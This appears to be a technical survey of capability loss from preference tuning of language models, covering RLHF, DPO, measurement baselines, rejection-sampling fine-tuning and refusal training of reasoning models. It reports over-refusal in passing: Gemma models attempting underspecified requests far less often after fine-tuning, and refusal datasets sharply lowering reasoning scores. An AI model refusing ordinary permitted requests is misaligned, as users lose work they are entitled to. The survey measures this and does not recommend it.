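# Reducing capability loss in preference-tuned language models: rejection sampling, mixed training and multi-objective reward

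## What capability loss is, and how to tell whether a remedy works

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in stages, and the later stages usually include preference tuning, which trains the model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. Preference tuning makes assistants more useful, but it can lower their scores on tasks they handled before, such as translating a sentence or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call this drop the alignment tax, or capability loss.

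Developers have tried three main remedies. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws several answers from the model and trains it on those that score best. Replay mixes data from an earlier training stage into the tuning. A multi-objective reward scores each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and correctness, then combines the scores. Each remedy changes some step of the standard training procedure, so that procedure needs explaining first.

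### From pretraining to preference tuning

In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, also called weights) to raise the probability the model gives to each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions badly because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

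OpenAI's method for closing that gap became the template for much later work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to its pretrained model GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

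The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself.

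In the last stage the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this stage as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\ y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\ -\ \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

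Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\theta$ denotes its parameters. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tuning prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the answers that $\pi_\theta$ generates. The reward model $r_\phi$ has parameters $\phi$, which stay fixed at this stage. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.

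The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each answer, so if the model is now ten times as likely as the SFT model to give an answer, that answer's reward falls by about $2.3\beta$.

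Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. They don't list protecting old abilities as a reason, and the penalty protects them only indirectly, because it is averaged over the tuning prompts. If those prompts contain no French, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in how the model translates French, even though tuning changes the same weights the model uses to translate.

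Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The penalized objective has an exact solution: the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this says that any model implies a reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is hard to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, where only the gap between two answers counts. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on human comparisons:

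$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ holds comparisons, with $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one, and the average runs over them. $s_\theta$ is positive for an answer that the model is more likely to give than the reference model is, and negative for one it is less likely to give. The other symbols keep their meaning. At the start the two models are identical, so $s_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with the largest steps on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. But the loss depends only on the gap between $s_\theta$ for the two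 answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

DPO needs less memory than PPO, with two models loaded instead of four, according to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. They also note a difference that matters for forgetting: PPO trains on answers the current model generates (on-policy data), whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

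### What a lower score can mean

Suppose a model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly before preference tuning and 50% afterwards. The ability behind the missing ten points may be gone from the weights, or it may be intact but the usual prompt no longer elicits it. The model may also find the right answers as often as before but format them in a way the scoring script rejects, cut them short, or decline to give them. These cases need quite different repairs, but a developer can't tell them apart from the score alone.

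A model can stop using an ability it still has, and this is clearest in a small, controlled setting. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The deleted rules' share of the output soon fell from one half to near zero. Yet when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what followed. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps than the output took to change, before the internal representations decayed.

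The same team pretrained a model on English and French and then continued on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. When the team put French back into the training data soon after that, the model recovered it immediately, but its ability to relearn dropped sharply once the representations had begun to decay. This suggests that one can test whether an ability that seems lost is still recoverable by retraining briefly on the old task and measuring how fast the score returns. Another test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the relevant information from the network's internal activations. Trying a different prompt is easier than either, but if the model still fails, that is only weak evidence that the ability is gone.

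The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to changes in training. Halving the learning rate (the size of each training step) roughly doubled the time until the behaviour disappeared and quadrupled the time until the representations did. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a steady push removing the behaviour and accumulated random noise removing the representations. A penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of representations, but the behaviour vanished as quickly as before. A remedy could therefore preserve representations without changing the benchmark score. These results come from supervised fine-tuning on narrowed data, mostly in small models, and do not show whether the alignment tax of a large assistant is mostly suppression or mostly erasure.

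Changes in format, length and refusal rate are easier to catch, provided someone measures them. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 existing benchmarks by whether they measure what a model can do when prompted well (CAN), what it does by default, such as refusing or writing at length (WILL), or how reliably it follows formats and protocols (HOW). After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge exam) and 0.7% on IFEval (instruction following), but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma models in the same study attempted underspecified requests 54.9% less often, mostly because they refused instead. Ordinary benchmarks don't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. The CAN scores rest largely on benchmark accuracy, so a drop in them does not show whether the model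 has lost an ability or the ability has only become harder to elicit.

The scorer can also understate a model's accuracy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a DPO experiment in which accuracy was 0.616 with exact string matching but 0.988 with a scorer that accepted "1" for "Item 1".

A net score also hides how many answers changed in each direction. A fall of three points may mean that the model lost three questions in a hundred, or that it lost fifteen and gained twelve. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right answers separately, and corrects multiple-choice results for guessing. Without this correction, a model that guesses at random among four options before and after tuning will go from right to wrong on nearly 19% of the questions (one quarter times three quarters) without having forgotten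 anything.

### Loss compared with what

"Before tuning" has at least two meanings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports falls on reading comprehension, translation and other tasks "compared to GPT-3", the pretrained model. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on an open pretrained model and measured the alignment tax as the drop from that SFT model to the preference-tuned one. Xiao and colleagues define the tax the same way.

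The two quantities differ by whatever SFT did to the score, and SFT can move it either way. In this table the scores are invented:

| | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference tuning | Tax against pretrained | Tax against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT lowers the score | 62 | 58 | 55 | 7 | 3 |
| SFT raises the score | 50 | 58 | 55 | −5 | 3 |

Preference tuning lowers the score by three points in both rows. Measured from the pretrained model, the first row shows a loss of more than six points and the second shows a gain. Percentages from papers that use different baselines are therefore not comparable, but they are easy to confuse because both kinds of paper call the quantity the alignment tax.

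The SFT model is the better starting point for judging a remedy that acts during preference tuning, because it isolates the stage the remedy is meant to repair. Starting from the pretrained model instead measures the capability loss from the whole conversion into an assistant. One reason to use this baseline for replay of pretraining text is that replay can restore abilities that SFT had already damaged. Measured from the SFT model, it may then seem to recover more than was lost. Thede and colleagues start from released models that already follow instructions and measure what further training does to them, which is closer to the situation of a company adapting someone else's assistant.

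### The recovered share and what it costs

To put remedies from different papers on one scale, it helps to ask what fraction of the loss each one removes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score with remedy} - \text{score after plain tuning}}{\text{score before} - \text{score after plain tuning}}$$

"Plain tuning" means the same preference tuning without the remedy. A ratio of zero means the remedy did nothing, 100% means it removed the whole loss, and a negative value means it made the loss worse. The ratio was calculated for this report from the papers' published scores and does not appear in the papers themselves.

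A remedy can preserve some capability but lose some of the preference gain that tuning was meant to produce. In an invented example, a benchmark score falls from 60 to 50 under plain tuning and to 57 with a remedy, so the recovered share is (57 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 70%. But plain tuning raises the average reward by 2.0 over the SFT model, and tuning with the remedy raises it by only 1.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if every answer improved by the average amount, people would prefer the tuned model's answers to the SFT model's 88% of the time with plain tuning and 83% of the time with the remedy.

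Any method that makes the model change less will reduce capability loss, including stopping tuning early. Plain tuning passed through a gain of 1.6 on its way to 2.0, so a remedy that ends at 1.6 has to beat the benchmark score the plainly tuned model had at that point.

If capability fell in step with the reward gain, plain tuning had lost 8 of its 10 points by the time its gain reached 1.6, and stood at 52. The remedy's 57 is then an improvement of five points at equal reward. If most of the damage came later, the plain run may still have stood at 57 at that point, and stopping there would have given the same result without the remedy. If it stood at 58, stopping was the better choice. The 70% is the same in every case, so we need the intermediate scores to tell which is true.

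Capability does not always fall in a straight line as reward rises. Lin and colleagues found that reading comprehension and translation declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. A remedy could therefore look much better than early stopping on one of these tasks and no better on another.

A trade-off curve plots benchmark score (vertical axis) against reward gain (horizontal axis). Saved checkpoints of the plain run trace the curve for early stopping, from the SFT model at the left, with no reward gain and no loss of benchmark score, to the finished model at the right. Each remedy traces its own curve as the developer varies its strength, such as the coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty or the amount of replayed text. A remedy improves on early stopping where its curve is higher. The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other setting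 beats on one axis without losing on the other.

Lin and colleagues included early stopping among their baselines for this reason, and every basic method they tried recovered capability but lost some reward. Thede and colleagues saw a similar pattern in domain adaptation, where keeping the model closer to the original reduced both forgetting and the gain on legal tasks. When a paper reports benchmark scores for a single tuned model but little about the reward it gave up, readers can't tell how the remedy compares with early stopping. The share of lost capability recovered is then probably best read as an upper limit on what the remedy adds beyond early stopping. Even that limit holds only if the plain run scored no lower on the benchmarks when its reward gain matched that of the model with the remedy than it did at the end of training.

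The horizontal axis also has a weakness, because the reward model only approximates human preferences. OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time. Reward models can also use different scales, so a gain of 1.6 in one paper may not be equivalent to a gain of 1.6 in another. The rate at which people, or an independent judge model, prefer the new answers is a more reliable measure when a study reports it.

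### When the original loss is small

The recovered share is nearly worthless when the original loss is small, because it is calculated by dividing by that loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plain tuning lowers a score from 60 to 59 and a remedy brings it to 59.5, a recovered share of 50%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score near 60 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so plain tuning could as easily have scored 59.8, and the same remedy would then have a recovered share of −150%. In the earlier example, where the loss was ten points, raising the plain-tuning score by the same 0.8 points only changes the recovered share from 70% to 67%. Scoring both models on the same questions reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

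Averages over several benchmarks have the same problem. If a remedy restores 7 of 10 lost points on one test and turns a loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5 on another, the shares recovered are 70% and 200%, and their mean is a nonsensical 135%. Adding up the points before dividing gives 8 points recovered out of 10.5 lost, or 76%.

When a loss is small, it is better to drop the ratio and test whether the loss is large enough to be worth repairing. An equivalence test does this. The experimenter decides in advance how large a change would be too small to matter, and counts the ability as preserved only if the data rule out anything larger. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because an experiment with low statistical power is likely to miss a real loss. Yuan set the margin at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 items in each task, and required the 90% confidence interval for the change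 to lie wholly within it. Yuan concedes that the choice of 5 points is a matter of judgment, and a developer who cares about a two-point loss would need a narrower margin and many more questions.

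## How large the loss is without a remedy

Later work shows that large models also lose capability, although early measurements (two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) suggested that the loss mainly affects small models. The number of points a large model loses depends heavily on the task and how it is scored.

### Small models and large ones

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a much lighter intervention than preference tuning, a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They compared models' scores with and without the prompt in front of each problem, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two sets of Python problems, the prompt made the small models clearly worse but helped the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On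 Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Formatting changes to the Lambada text affected scores far more than the prompt did.

Askell and colleagues cautioned that heavier interventions might still reduce capability. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied reinforcement learning against a reward model. They averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models showed what the team called "severe" alignment taxes. The 13B and 52B models scored higher than their pretrained versions when the prompt held only the question (zero-shot), and about the same when it also held solved examples (few-shot). Solved examples already show an untuned model what sort of answer to give, so much of the zero-shot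 gain probably comes from a better grasp of the task, not new knowledge. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only test on which the large tuned models did not beat their pretrained versions.

The same pattern appeared on code, which is a harder test because the preference data contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues took models they had already trained on Python, tuned them on ordinary conversations, and found that the small ones got worse at programming while the larger ones improved. They also noted that the conversations came mostly from 52B models, which weakens the comparison across sizes because the data already resembled what a large model would write, so the small models had to change more.

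Model size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's InstructGPT lost points on translation and reading comprehension even though its largest version had more than 52 billion parameters. None of Anthropic's seven tests involved translation.

OpenAI found no average loss in its next comparison, which gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after preference tuning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the average score as 73.7% before tuning and 74.0% after. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%. Chance could account for either change, since the first is a difference of four questions out of 40 and the second three out of 44. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its way of sampling answers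 probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The result is good evidence against a large average loss on multiple-choice exams, but the comparison did not test tasks such as translation.

### Larger models since 2023

Several developers now publish both the pretrained and the finished version of a model, so outsiders can compare them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) does this for six model families in 101 languages. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs in one inflected word. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

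The largest model in every family scored lower after post-training. The drop averaged 3.5 points, ranging from 1.0 for Qwen 3.5 (35B) to 9.5 for Gemma 4 (31B). These two models are nearly the same size, which suggests that the developer's training recipe matters more than scale, a view Chen and Jumelet share. Scores fell slightly less in the rarest languages than in the most common ones, by 2.8 points compared with 3.3. But in the rarest languages the models were never far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the loss was a larger share of the pretrained models' lead over guessing, about 18% compared with 7% in the most common languages.

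The choice of test changes this result. When Chen and Jumelet instead asked the models which sentence was correct, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.6%. Gemma 4 lost 2.1 points instead of 9.5, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gained. Llama 3 scored near chance on this version both before and after tuning, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Part of the larger drop may come from formatting, because the finished models saw each sentence in their chat format and the pretrained models saw it as plain text. Bai and colleagues had already warned about this kind of measurement. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so a test with fixed options may offer only answers the tuned model would hardly ever write.

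Tests that require a written answer have the opposite bias. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) asks for literary and linguistic analysis, and human graders gave DeepSeek V3 40.5% on 222 questions, while its pretrained version got 2.7%. Post-training probably didn't teach the model that much about literature. Much of the gap probably arises because a pretrained model continues text instead of answering, and because the two versions had different prompts and output limits. A gain this large could easily mask a real loss of knowledge.

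*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares answers to individual questions before and after post-training. It finds that a low to moderate share of the pretrained model's right answers become wrong, and that on mathematics and logic a moderate to large share of its wrong answers become right.

All these comparisons cover all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether preference tuning itself caused a loss. There seems to be no public before-and-after comparison for the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders can't make one because the developers don't release the pretrained versions.

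### One tuning run, three tasks

Small open models allow tighter control, but the results are still noisy. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 variants of DPO on grade-school mathematics at 1.5B parameters. According to Yuan's summary, none reliably beat the original. Li also found a bug that had made training identical under every random seed. After the bug was fixed, repeated runs of some methods at 3B had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so a loss of one or two points in a single run may be due to chance. According to the paper's title, the ranking of tuning methods also inverts with model scale, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

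Yuan's experiment deals with this noise better than most. It used eight seeds, and according to Yuan's own records, the analysis plan was fixed before six of them ran. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which had already been through SFT on questions about company filings. Yuan then tuned it on preference pairs, holding back 98 of the 647 for testing. In 447 pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, the preferred answer was a correct software tool call and the rejected one was a call to the wrong tool.

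The loss function was DPO with two changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{s_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{s_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and dividing by it stops the model from improving the objective through length alone. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, which keeps that answer from becoming less likely. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ were 0.5.

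Yuan then measured three tasks with 160 items each. Extraction asks for a company's ticker symbol, a section and a date from a passage. The JSON task asks for a tool call in a structured data format. Routing asks for one of five fixed labels that say what kind of query the user has made. These are the accuracies before and after tuning, averaged over the eight seeds:

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval, resampling items | Within 5 points? |
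|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

With exact matching alone, extraction would have appeared to collapse about halfway through training, when the exact score was 0.616 and the tolerant score was 0.988. In one seed, 72 of the 160 answers failed the exact match, but 69 of those had the right content in another form. Yuan noticed this in a pilot run and set the tolerant rule before the main experiment. By the end of training, only 9% of answers still had the altered form, so a developer who checked only the final model would have seen a much smaller apparent loss. If a downstream program needs "Item 1" and receives "1", that is a real fault, but it is a formatting fault and easy to repair.

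Routing scores fell even with lenient scoring. The scorer ignored capitalization and any text after the label, yet the score dropped in every seed, to between 49% and 77%. Two kinds of error contributed. Invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, peaked at 19.6% of answers around mid-training and then fell to 10.6%, while valid but wrong labels rose throughout, reaching 25.8%. The partial recovery late in training therefore came from better formatting, even as the model got worse at choosing among the labels.

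The JSON loss is small but real. Across the eight seeds, the model got 45 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected none, though only two were wrong at the start. In 35 of the 45, the model chose the right tool but gave the wrong ticker.

Yuan hypothesizes that routing declined most because its one-label answers are the furthest in style from the long analyses that the preference data rewarded. The preference data contained no extraction examples either, yet the model kept its extraction ability, perhaps because at least half of the extraction items concerned the same companies and sections as the preference pairs. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

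The experiment is also limited to one small model, synthetic pairs that are easy to tell apart, and a trained add-on module with only 0.034% as many parameters as the model. It has no control run without the SFT term. That term may have protected the model, but it also trains the model directly on long analyses, so it could have caused some of the routing loss. The thirty-point loss was measured with DPO and the SFT term combined, and the loss under plain DPO could be larger or smaller.

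### Training reasoning models to refuse

Some of the largest published losses come from safety tuning of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32B Qwen model, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. This is supervised fine-tuning on refusals, with no preference comparisons or reward model, so the loss is not an estimate of what general preference tuning does. The loss is also measured from a different baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the reasoning model before safety training.

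Huang and colleagues tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal, and SafeChain with a long chain of reasoning. The tests were competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
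|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than it had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain removed about half the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. The SafeChain paper had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found no improvement on any of their three tests.

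They describe the result as a trade-off that seems unavoidable, but their own results vary between models. On LIMO, another 32B reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points and left the rate of harmful answers about the same (29.5% before, 30.5% after). On a third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the score by 1.0 point, or two of GPQA's 198 questions. All these runs used one learning rate and one number of passes through the data. Luo and colleagues had found that the learning rate strongly affects how fast a behaviour disappears, so a lower rate might have reduced the loss.

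The loss also appears in a smaller model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B on three safety datasets. Its average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 40.7% with STAR-1 and 21.1% with R1-ACT. STAR-1 and R1-ACT both brought the model's average on three safety tests to 98.4%, but its reasoning average fell nearly 20 points further with R1-ACT. The exact size of these losses is less certain than their direction, because Xie and colleagues allowed only 5,000 tokens for the working and the answer together. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary 7B Qwen model, which suggests that the limit was cutting some of its answers short.

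### Which losses are real

A loss is more credible if it persists when the scorer changes. Yuan's routing loss does, so it is established for the model and data that produced it. The mid-training collapse in extraction was an artefact. The losses from DirectRefusal are probably real, because they appear in four models and two studies, and a fall from 91.6% to 48.8% on 500 problems is far beyond sampling noise. It is still unclear whether the models lost the ability to reason or learned from the short fixed examples to stop reasoning at length.

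The grammar losses are harder to classify, because they shrink when the experimenter asks the model for an answer instead of measuring its probabilities. In Yuan's data, fairly similar drops in probability came with very different drops in accuracy. On the JSON task, the model's average per-token probability for the correct answer fell to about 35% of its earlier value, and accuracy dropped by 3.5 points. On routing, the probability fell to about 23% of its earlier value, and accuracy dropped by 30 points. Gemma 4's 9.5-point loss may therefore be a real change in its probabilities that has little effect on users. For general preference tuning of large models, the evidence supports modest losses on particular tasks, not a uniform decline.

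## Rejection sampling: training on the model's own best answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning replaces the reinforcement learning stage with more supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model wrote and a scorer selected. The model could already write those answers, so training on them should change it less than training on text from elsewhere. How much it changes depends mostly on how many answers the developer samples and how often the process repeats.

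### The procedure

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (short for "reward ranked fine-tuning"), describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 at a time.
2. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt from the current model. They tried 8, 16 and 32.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the others.
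5. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers, exactly as in SFT.

The updated model then answers a new batch of prompts, and the loop continues until the average reward stops rising. That took 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 answers per prompt, and 15 to 18 rounds with 8 answers.

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the model gives four answers (the scores are invented):

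| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starch recrystallizes faster in the cold, so freeze the loaf instead | 1.9 |
| The cold makes the starch harden | 1.2 |
| The fridge dries the bread out | 0.4 |
| It depends on the bread | −0.7 |

The model trains on the first answer alone, which makes each of that answer's tokens more likely after the prompt. Only the order of the scores matters, so the first answer would have entered the training set in the same way if its lead had been 7 points instead of 0.7, or if all four answers had been poor.

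Dong and colleagues ran the loop on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already undergone SFT on conversations. With 32 answers per prompt, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29. They did not test translation or reading comprehension. The closest they came to measuring capability was perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. They computed it on held-out preferred answers from the same kind of conversation.

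In their results, a PPO run that reached a reward of 2.16 raised perplexity from 3.78 to 4.47, while a rejection-sampling run that reached 2.14 raised it only to 3.92. If the PPO run counts as plain tuning, the recovered share is about 80%. But the two runs differed in more than the algorithm, because full PPO training did not fit in memory and the PPO run trained only a small add-on module. Perplexity here also measures how well the model predicts assistant-style conversation, which is a poor stand-in for the abilities that preference tuning tends to damage. Rejection sampling had the advantage only once the reward passed about 1.85. It changed the model a good deal in its first rounds, and Dong and colleagues concede that it may not beat PPO when a developer wants only a slight modification.

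### How far one round can move the model

Selection can only change how often each of the model's existing answers appears. Picking the best of four samples makes any answer at most four times as common, because it has only four chances to be drawn.

The exact factor depends on rank. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer, and suppose each individual answer is very unlikely, so that repeats don't matter. For that answer to win, all the other $n-1$ samples must score below it, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could have been the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's frequency by $n u^{n-1}$. With $n=4$, the top answer becomes four times as common and a median answer half as common. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, for which $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$. The result is

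$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi\big]\ \le\ \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of its best-of-$n$ answers.

Many papers had treated this formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. It is close to exact for long open-ended answers, where the same text almost never appears twice, and can be far too high for short factual ones. They also showed that best-of-$n$ answers beat ordinary ones at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time:

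| Answers per prompt | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% |

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The selected answers are typically about twice as likely under the new distribution as under the old one at 0.64 nats, and about twelve times as likely at 2.50 nats.

These numbers matter because *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets. But the bound describes the selected answers before any training, and the fine-tuned model can move further. Best-of-4 selection can raise an answer's probability from one in a million to at most four in a million, whereas the SFT loss on that answer keeps falling until its probability reaches one. Several passes over a small batch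 could therefore push the model well past the bound on those prompts, and the bound does not apply to any other prompts.

Repeated rounds also weaken the bound. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that taking the best of $n$ from a distribution that is already best-of-$n$ is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ from the original, so $M$ rounds are equivalent to best-of-$n^M$. Three rounds with four answers each amount to best-of-64, with a bound of 3.17 nats. Ten rounds with 32 answers each give a bound of nearly 34 nats, which is no practical constraint.

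That arithmetic assumes each round copies the selected distribution perfectly, and actual training falls well short of this. In the RAFT experiment, the original model's best-of-32 answers had an average reward of 3.43, but the trained model's average was only 2.29 after all the rounds.

A developer can also subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before ranking the answers. When Dong and colleagues did this with eight answers per prompt, a coefficient of 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Perplexity hardly changed, so by their own measure the penalty gave no detectable protection against capability loss.

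### The Llama 2 regression

The best-known case of capability loss under this method comes from Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023). Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model with human feedback. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth, then added PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples. The smaller models learned from its answers, so their training data was not on-policy.

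For the first three versions, Meta trained each model only on samples from the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but some capabilities got worse. For example, the paper reports that version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training set, which is effectively a form of replay.

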